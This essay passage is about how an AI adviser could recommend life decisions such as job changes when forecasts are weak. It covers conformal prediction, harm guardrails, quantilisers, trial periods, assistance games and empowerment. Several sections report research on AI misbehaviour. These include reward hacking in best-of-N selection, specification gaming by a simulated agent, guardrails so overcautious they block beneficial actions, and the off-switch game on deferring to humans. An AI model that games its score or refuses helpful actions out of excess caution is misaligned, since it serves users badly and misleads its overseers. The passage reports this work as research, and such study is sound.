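Wang and colleagues examine decisions of that second kind. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that forecast a person's future with machine learning and make decisions about that person based on the forecast. They studied eight such systems in detail, including ones for pre-trial detention, child protection and hiring, and raised seven objections that they believe apply to all eight. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until their developers show otherwise.

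Two of the objections apply directly to weak forecasts: that social outcomes are hard to predict, and that an accurate outcome forecast may still lead to a bad decision. For example, extra teaching won't keep a student in school if they are likely to leave because their family is moving away. If a court sets a high bail because it expects someone to reoffend, the bail itself can make reoffending more likely. Wang and colleagues also reject the claim by Kleinberg and colleagues that many policy decisions resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella. They found no real case in which a decision-maker could identify the best action without knowing its effects.

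Their standard is stricter when the consequences are severe, when the person has little choice, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. By the German figures, if an office used the same model to cut benefits instead of offering help, 58 of every 100 people whose benefits it cut for expected long-term unemployment would have found work within a year.

The critique has limits, because the researchers deliberately picked consequential systems and had only partial or circumstantial evidence for many of their objections. They also concede that human judgement, the usual alternative, is noisy, costly and biased. For scarce opportunities such as college places, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery doesn't require predicting who will succeed, but it gives up whatever small benefit a weak forecast would have brought.

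### Effects that nobody can foresee

In the ten-action example, the forecasts were noisy but still contained some information. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have no information at all about most consequences of our actions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* lay out the argument. Many actions, even trivial ones, affect who will be born, and everything those people do is then a consequence too. We can foresee only a tiny part of the total, so Lenman concludes that we can't choose actions well by their consequences.

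Lenman considers consequences for everyone, for all time. One person's welfare is a much narrower subject, but chance can still affect it greatly. For example, someone who stops to answer the phone may catch a later train and meet a future spouse on it.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, uses the mathematics of random walks to show that such effects don't cancel out over a lifetime. Suppose an action leads to 100 independent chance events, each equally likely to raise or lower a person's welfare by 0.1. The typical size of their total is √100 × 0.1 = 1, about three times the average benefit of the best-looking action in the example.

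Unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. If answering the phone and ignoring it are equally likely to lead to a happy marriage, that possibility adds nothing to the expected difference between them. Which action is better in expectation then depends on the foreseeable effects, though that action may still turn out worse by chance.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without restriction. If all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red could be one half (red or not red) or one in ten (if you list ten colours). Greaves replies that this rules out only the unrestricted principle. A restricted version still seems right when the stories are exact mirror images, and medical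 researchers rely on similar reasoning when they start a trial without favouring any result.

Greaves thinks the reply fails in what she calls complex cases. In these, we have some reason to think that one action's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the other action, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Because the arguments on each side are different as well as inconclusive, we have no ground for treating the two sides as equally likely. Her main example is saving children from malaria, which also affects the size of the population, and that effect could be good or bad. She says that choosing a degree, accepting a job and deciding whether to have children are complex in the same way.

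The table sorts some long-term effects of quitting a job.

| Kind of effect | Example | What it adds to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Known tendency | Long unemployment lowers satisfaction | Its size times the change in its probability |
| Mirror-image chance (simple case) | Meeting a future spouse at one workplace or at another much like it | Nothing in expectation |
| Opposing tendencies of unknown weight (complex case) | Taking a risk may build confidence, or may strain a marriage | Unclear |

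New evidence can move an effect from one row to another. A road accident on the way to work is a mirror-image chance if the two commutes are alike, but a known tendency if one is twice as long. A long trial can also settle a complex case for a group, because it measures the total effect and no one has to weigh the reasons. Before researchers saw the tax records from Moving to Opportunity, they had reasons to expect that moving would help children (safer streets, better schools) and reasons to expect harm (lost friends). The records gave an average effect on earnings that included all of these, but not how much each one mattered for any one child.

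Uncertain reliability produces a similar problem. If the reliability of the forecast for emigrating could be between 0.05 and 0.20, its corrected value could be between 0.15 and 0.60, while the insomnia treatment is worth 0.25. Greaves suggests representing such doubt with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Under one rule she considers, both actions are permissible because neither is better on every probability in the set. A more cautious adviser might prefer the treatment because its lowest plausible value is higher. Greaves grants that the orthodox answer, which is to settle on one probability and act on it, may be correct.

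Philosophers disagree about how much of this is a real obstacle. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she believes. J. M. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues more hopefully, on statistical grounds, that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that we have good reason to follow them. Greaves observes that most people make everyday decisions somewhat arbitrarily and are not much troubled by it. An AI adviser's arbitrary choices could matter more than one person's, because the adviser might resolve the same doubt the same way for millions of users.

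## Ways to act well when effects cannot be foreseen

Shrinkage makes a weak forecast better calibrated but adds no information. In the example with ten actions, the best-looking action would still leave 36 per cent of people worse off, and the adviser would still have to tell each user something. The adviser could admit how little it knows, limit the damage a bad forecast can do, or rely more on trial and error and on the user's own judgement.

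### Stating a range

An adviser is well calibrated if events it gives a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. Calibration keeps users from relying too heavily on a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast informative. If 20 per cent of people who change careers go back within two years, an adviser who gives everyone a 20 per cent chance of going back is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help to decide who should change.

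Conformal prediction turns any model's forecasts into ranges that contain the real outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent of the time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a simple version in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*.

1. Train a model on some of the people in a dataset.
2. Forecast the outcomes of 99 other people from the same dataset and record the size of each error.
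3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 2.7 points.
4. For a new person, give a range from 2.7 points below the forecast to 2.7 points above it.

If the new person comes from the same population as the other 99, the model's error for that person is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it is among the 90 smallest. This holds however bad the model is, but a worse model produces wider ranges.

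Ranges for life satisfaction would be very wide. Suppose satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points and a model has an R² of 0.3, about the best that Oparina and colleagues achieved. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90 per cent range spans 5.5 points, compared with 6.6 for guessing the average. The adviser could tell a user only that their satisfaction will probably be between 4 and 10.

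Ranges for effects are wider still. Nobody observes the effect on an individual, so there are no forecast errors to sort. With data from a randomised trial, an adviser could make one 95 per cent range for the user's satisfaction if they take the action and another for their satisfaction if they don't. Both ranges will be correct at least 90 per cent of the time. The range for the effect then runs from the bottom of the first range minus the top of the second to the top of the first minus the bottom of the second. With the same model, a forecast benefit of 0.5 points would have a range from about −6 to 7.

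The promised 90 or 95 per cent is also an average over everyone. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose ranges are right for 95 per cent of patients but for none of those under 25. This could happen if the under-25s were 4 per cent of patients and the ranges were right for 99 per cent of the rest. They explain that, without further assumptions, a method that guaranteed that rate for every possible set of personal characteristics would have to give ranges that were infinitely wide on average, which would make it useless.

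Even to guarantee that ranges contain the true outcome 95 per cent of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, rather than for each person, a researcher can provably do little better than give everyone a 99.5 per cent range. If errors follow a bell curve, that range is about 43 per cent wider than a 95 per cent range. But guarantees for a few large groups chosen in advance are achievable, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). An adviser could therefore promise reliable ranges for each age band, but not for each user.

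Even the average guarantee can fail once people act on the forecasts. Suppose an AI adviser tells millions of users that electricians earn well, and so many retrain that wages fall. Ranges based on earlier electricians' wages will then be wrong. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) measures this feedback with a number L, which limits how far the population can shift for a given change in the forecasting rule. In the paper's example of a bank that lends to applicants above a cutoff credit score, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment, multiplied by the greatest density of applicants at any score.

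If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the promised coverage and ranges narrow enough to rule anything out. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but requires roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much when L is 0.5 and 100 times as much when L is 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro also assume that the operator keeps retraining the model until both it and the population stop changing. A bank could do this within a few years, but for forecasts of people's lives ten years ahead, each round of retraining would take a decade.

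### Choosing by a low estimate

A range shows the user how uncertain a forecast is. A system can also take uncertainty into account when it chooses, by ranking options according to

cautious score = forecast − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An option with a high but doubtful forecast then loses to one with a lower, more reliable forecast.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested a way to penalise unusual answers to maths problems. A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model, which scores how good an answer looks, picked one. As the number of answers grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and then fell to 71.5 per cent at 512, because larger pools contained more bad answers that the reward model overrated. Yu, Wu and Block then trained another network to predict the reward model's internal numbers for typical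 answers. A large prediction error meant the answer was probably unusual, so they lowered its score. This raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1 per cent.

On a set of harder reasoning tasks with 512 candidate answers per problem, choosing by the raw score gave the right answer only 1.7 per cent of the time. Choosing by the cautious score raised this to 11.0 per cent, and ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer raised it to 22.1 per cent. A forecast can therefore be bad enough that ignoring it works better than using it cautiously. Yu and colleagues could measure this, and compare different penalty strengths (λ), because every problem had a known answer. Developers can't tune λ this way for advice about the next ten years of someone's life.

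Caution also biases a system towards inaction. In the ten-action example, the best action has a corrected forecast of 0.34 on average, but the remaining uncertainty about each action has a standard deviation of 0.97. If the adviser subtracts one standard deviation, the best action scores −0.63 on average, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The adviser would recommend an action to only about one user in 15,000, and everyone else would miss an average benefit of 0.34.

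Doing nothing scores 0 only because the adviser in the example measures every effect against it. A person who stays in a miserable job is also taking a risk. If the adviser measured effects against leaving instead, the same penalty would apply to staying. This kind of caution favors whichever option the designer treats as the default, so the designer needs to choose a good one.

Another cautious method is to forecast each option's effect with several models and use the lowest forecast. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments by Coste and colleagues in which this kind of caution substantially reduced the damage from choosing by an imperfect score. However, some errors remained because all the models shared them. If every model were trained on records that omit people's savings, even the lowest forecast for quitting could be too high.

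### Limits on the chance of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks it if the chance of serious harm could be too high. The guardrail weights several theories of how the world works by how plausible each is given the data.

| Theory | Plausibility | Chance that the action does harm |
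|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 40% |

The weighted average chance of harm is 6.1 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 10 per cent would allow the action. But if theory C is true, the real chance is 40 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest chance of harm given by any theory that is plausible enough. One of their rules ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least α times the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.2, the guardrail keeps only A and B. The highest chance of harm is then 5 per cent, so it allows the action. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C and blocks the action.

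Bengio and colleagues prove that, if the true theory is among those considered and α is small enough, the true chance of harm is very likely no higher than this estimate. In a simulated test, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions and "exploded" if a reward exceeded a threshold. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often exploded. Values in between performed much like the simple weighted average. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem.

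A limit on the chance of harm can also block actions that make people safer. Suppose a patient has a 60 per cent chance of dying without an operation and a 30 per cent chance with it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that rejects an action when its estimated chance of harm crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 20 per cent, it would reject the operation. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by too much compared with withholding it. If the patient would have the operation only after seeing the AI's prediction, this guardrail would release the prediction. This is a better rule, but it requires a forecast of how much the release would change the odds of harm, whereas the simple threshold requires only a forecast of the chance of harm if the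 action is taken.

### Choosing at random among good ordinary actions

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which limits harm without estimating it. It starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might plausibly take, ranks them by forecast benefit and picks one at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, says that a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the ordinary actions.

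The proof is short. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the ordinary set, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. Choosing only from the top fraction q makes an action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so

expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) h(a),

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser chooses a. With 1,000 equally common actions and q = 0.1, it picks one of the top 100. Each of these has a chance of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If only one of the 1,000 actions is disastrous, the chance of choosing it is at most 1 per cent. A system that always picks the highest forecast could choose it every time.

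The right value of q depends on how much harm the forecasts miss. Suppose 1 per cent of ordinary actions each reduce welfare by 5 standard deviations, but a fault in the forecasts ranks them highest. The other actions and their forecasts are like those in the ten-action example. The table shows the average result for different values of q.

| q | Benefit from better choices | Loss from hidden harm | Total |
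|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies ordinary behaviour) | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | −0.50 | −0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | −5.00 | −5.00 |

Selection helps here when it is mild but does damage when it is strong. If there were no hidden harm, q = 0.1 would beat q = 0.5, so a developer choosing q would need some idea of how bad the hidden harm could be. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilisers offer the best guarantee when the forecasts may miss large harms but can't miss large benefits. If the missed harms and benefits could both be unlimited, only copying ordinary behaviour has any guarantee.

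Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, an agent that should have hopped forward learned to lean forward and fall over, because its score measured how far it leaned. In all three tasks, the quantilisers did better than agents that maximised the score, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

Newer AI systems show a similar trade-off when they spread their choice over several high-scoring options. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on AI models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but spreading the choice very widely lost most of the gain. Google DeepMind's *An Approach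 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt about limiting how hard an AI optimises, because this restricts all its planning and so would reduce performance too much.

A quantiliser gives weaker protection when it makes repeated choices. Suppose a user comes to harm only after three particular steps in a row, and people ordinarily take each step 10 per cent of the time, so ordinary behaviour leads to harm once in 1,000 cases. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately could take all three every time, making harm 1,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but only by assuming that the harm from each decision is independent of the harm from the others.

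A quantiliser also needs a safe set of ordinary actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. For life advice, the set could be what experienced human advisers recommend. But well-meant advice can do harm, as the Massachusetts counselling seems to have done, and a quantiliser based on such advice might do harm too.

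### Trying before committing

Many actions are easier to test than to forecast. Suppose an action raises a person's welfare by 1 point a year with a probability of 0.55, and otherwise lowers it by 1 point a year. Someone who commits to it for ten years can expect

10 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 1.0.

Now suppose they can try it for a year, learn whether it is good or bad for them, and stop if it is bad. The first year is worth 0.1 on average. With a probability of 0.55 they continue and gain 9 more points, so the total is

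0.1 + 0.55 × 9 = 5.05.

The forecast is the same in both cases and barely better than a coin toss, but being able to stop makes acting on it five times as valuable. Perfect foresight would be worth 5.5, so a trial year provides most of that value.

The gain depends on quick and accurate feedback. If people learn the sign of the effect only after k years, and they judge it correctly with probability a, the expected value of trying the action and following that judgement is

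0.1k + (10 − k)(a − 0.45).

| Years until feedback | Always right | Right 80% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05 | 3.25 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 4.15 | 2.75 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

If the judgement is right only 55 per cent of the time, trying is worth no more than committing. Going back can also involve a loss. If that loss is 3 points, because the old job has gone or the old flat is now more expensive, the value of a trial year with perfect feedback falls from 5.05 to 3.70.

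One survey answer before the change and one a year later would give fairly noisy feedback. Suppose satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points and noise makes up 28 to 41 per cent of its variance, as in the estimates cited earlier. The difference between the two answers would then have the right sign only 71 to 75 per cent of the time, even if nothing else in the person's life had changed. Averaging four answers before and four after, on different days, would raise this to about 87 to 91 per cent. An AI assistant that talks to a user every week could easily collect these answers.

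Early feedback can also mislead even when it is accurate. The example assumes that the effect is the same every year, but people adapt to some changes, and others are hard at first. A trainee nurse may be exhausted in the first year and happy in the fifth. A person who improves after a change might also have improved anyway, since a trial on oneself has no control group.

### Asking and deferring

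People often know things about themselves that no dataset contains. In the Dutch birth contest, Sivak and colleagues found that a simple regression on people's stated plans for children beat most of the survey models. An adviser can use this knowledge by asking people questions before recommending anything.

An assistance game describes such an adviser mathematically. A person and an AI act in the same environment and share a reward R(s, a; θ), where s is the situation, a is their actions and θ is what the person wants. Only the person knows θ at the start. The AI learns about it from what the person says and does, and can gain by asking a question or by waiting. It can't gain by misleading the person, as a model can in RLHF, because its reward depends on what the person wants rather than on a rating.

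Until recently, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a game based on Minecraft. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, and only the builder could see the chosen one. Working with a simulated builder, the assistant cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71 to 80 per cent. Human players also needed fewer actions with its help. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

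This success concerns uncertainty about what a person wants, not about what an action will do. Everyone in the game knows what happens when a player places a block. Someone thinking of leaving a job may know exactly what they want from work, and an assistant can learn this θ by asking questions. But neither of them knows whether the new employer will provide it, and more questions can't reveal that because it hasn't happened yet.

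The case for deferring to people is also weaker when they misjudge their own interests. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can carry out an action or first let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 0.55 and −1 otherwise. Going ahead is worth 0.10 on average. Letting the human decide is worth 0.55 on average if the human always judges the action correctly, and h − 0.45 if the human is right with probability h. The robot should therefore defer only if h is above 0.55.

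People probably pass that test when judging whether they enjoy their work, but they may fail it when predicting how they will feel five years after a loss, since Odermatt and Stutzer found that recently widowed people were much too pessimistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that a robot can be too sure of what an irrational human wants and stop deferring, or too unsure and defer so often that it is of little use.

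Asking can also give an answer that soon goes out of date. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an AI infers what people want from how they behave in their present circumstances, so its inferences may no longer apply once it has changed those circumstances. An assistant could learn everything about the musician's values and help her join the bank, where her values would change.

### Setting review points in advance

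A trial year works only if the person reconsiders at the end of it. People who have moved house or retrained may avoid admitting that the change was a mistake, so it helps to decide beforehand when to review it and what result would count against it.

Clinical researchers use adaptive treatment trials to study plans that change with a patient's response. In one common design, they randomly assign patients to a first treatment, check them on a set date, and randomly assign those who haven't improved to a second step, such as a higher dose or a different drug. The trial compares whole plans, for example "start with therapy, and add medication if there is no improvement by week eight". Nobody has to forecast which patients will respond to therapy, because the plan includes what to do for those who don't.

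An employment office could test its help for jobseekers in the same way. Suppose it randomly offers 800 people either coaching or a training course, and half of each group are still out of work at the review. It then assigns each person still out of work to more of the same help or to the other kind.

The second random assignment matters because people who score low at a review tend to score higher next time even without new help. If 59 per cent of the variation in single satisfaction answers is stable and the rest is noise, a group that scores 3 when the average is 7 will score about 4.6 next time, even if nothing in their lives has changed. An office that gave new help to everyone with a low score would see this rise of 1.6 points and could easily mistake it for an effect of the help.

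These trials need many people, since each stage divides them further. In the example, the second stage would have about 100 people in each of four groups. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2, researchers comparing two of these groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more. In the first stage, with 400 people in each group, they could detect differences of about 0.4. The result is still an average, so the plan that works better overall could be worse for some jobseekers.

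A review after weeks or months relies on an early measurement in place of the long-term outcome, so it has the weaknesses of any surrogate. Later reviews would catch more mistakes but leave people longer in whatever wasn't working.

### Aiming at what a person can do

Some researchers want assistants to increase people's control over their lives instead of forecasting what will make them happy. They call this control empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, build on a definition that uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. A person's effective empowerment over H steps is

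I(A; S_H | s),

where s is the present situation, A the person's next H actions and S_H the situation afterwards. Suppose a school leaver is equally likely to choose any of four courses. If each leads to a different career, their choice determines which of four futures they get, and their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four lead to the same warehouse job, the choice makes no difference and empowerment is 0.

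*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed empowerment as a goal for assistants because it is hard to work out what someone wants when there are many possibilities. Early tests mostly used simple games. Ellis and colleagues used existing programs to train a language model to help programmers. It learned to complete the longest stretch of code that another language model could easily predict, then stop where the next step was hard to predict and the programmer probably had a real decision to make.

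In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. The participants accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and deleted less of what they had accepted. A similar assistant for careers might fill in the application forms for a nursing course and compare the fees, but leave the choice of course to the user. That would be useful even if the assistant could not predict whether nursing would make the user happy.

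However, the study measured whether people liked the assistant while coding, not whether it left them better programmers a year later. And outside a text editor, an assistant can't increase people's control without forecasting what their actions will lead to. Whether an action increases someone's control also depends on H, how far ahead the assistant looks. A student who leaves university for a job may have more options next year, because she has money, but fewer in ten years, because many careers require a degree. An assistant that looked only one year ahead would encourage her to leave.

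More options are not always better. Mutual information measures how many different futures a person can reach, but not how good they are. A choice among ten equally dreary jobs provides 3.3 bits, while a choice between two excellent ones provides only 1 bit. An assistant that always maximised options would also advise against having a child or promising to stay with a partner, because both close off many futures, but some people value these commitments partly for that reason.

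Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated assistants that helped one user move around a grid shared with a bystander, for example by shifting boxes out of the way. In 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the rate depended heavily on the assistant's objective. If a couple were deciding whether to move abroad for one partner's career, an assistant that served only that partner could likewise leave the other with less influence.

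### Matching the method to the decision

Which method suits a decision depends on how much is at stake, how easily the person can reverse it, and how soon they will know whether it worked.

| Decision | Stakes | Going back | Feedback | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new sleep routine | Low | Easy | Days or weeks | Try it, even on a weak forecast |
| A different job | Moderate or high | Possible but costly | Months | Test it cheaply first, then set a review date |
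| A long retraining course | High | Possible, but the time is lost | Years | Ask what the user wants, and look for trials of similar courses |
| Major surgery | High | Impossible | Weeks or months | Compare the risks with and without it, and favour the better-tested option |
| Having a child | Very high | Impossible | Years | Give the facts and leave the choice to the person |
| Changing an AI's advice to millions of users | High in total | Easy for the developer, but not always for users | Months or years | Release it to a random group first, with limits on serious harm |

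Caution is most useful when a mistake would be serious and permanent, because an adviser can't learn from it in time to help the person who made it. It is least useful for small, reversible changes, where it would discourage people from trying things they could easily undo. Waiting isn't always the cautious choice, because someone who puts off having a child for ten years to keep their options open may then be unable to have one, even if that was the option they cared about most.

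For a user who wants to leave a job, an assistant could suggest taking a few days of leave to work alongside someone in the new role, or asking the old employer for a career break instead of resigning. It could also help the user save enough to get by if the move goes badly, and agree on a date six months later to compare how they feel with notes made before leaving. None of these steps requires predicting whether the user will be happier in the new job, though the user does need to predict whether the old employer would take them back, which they can do by asking.
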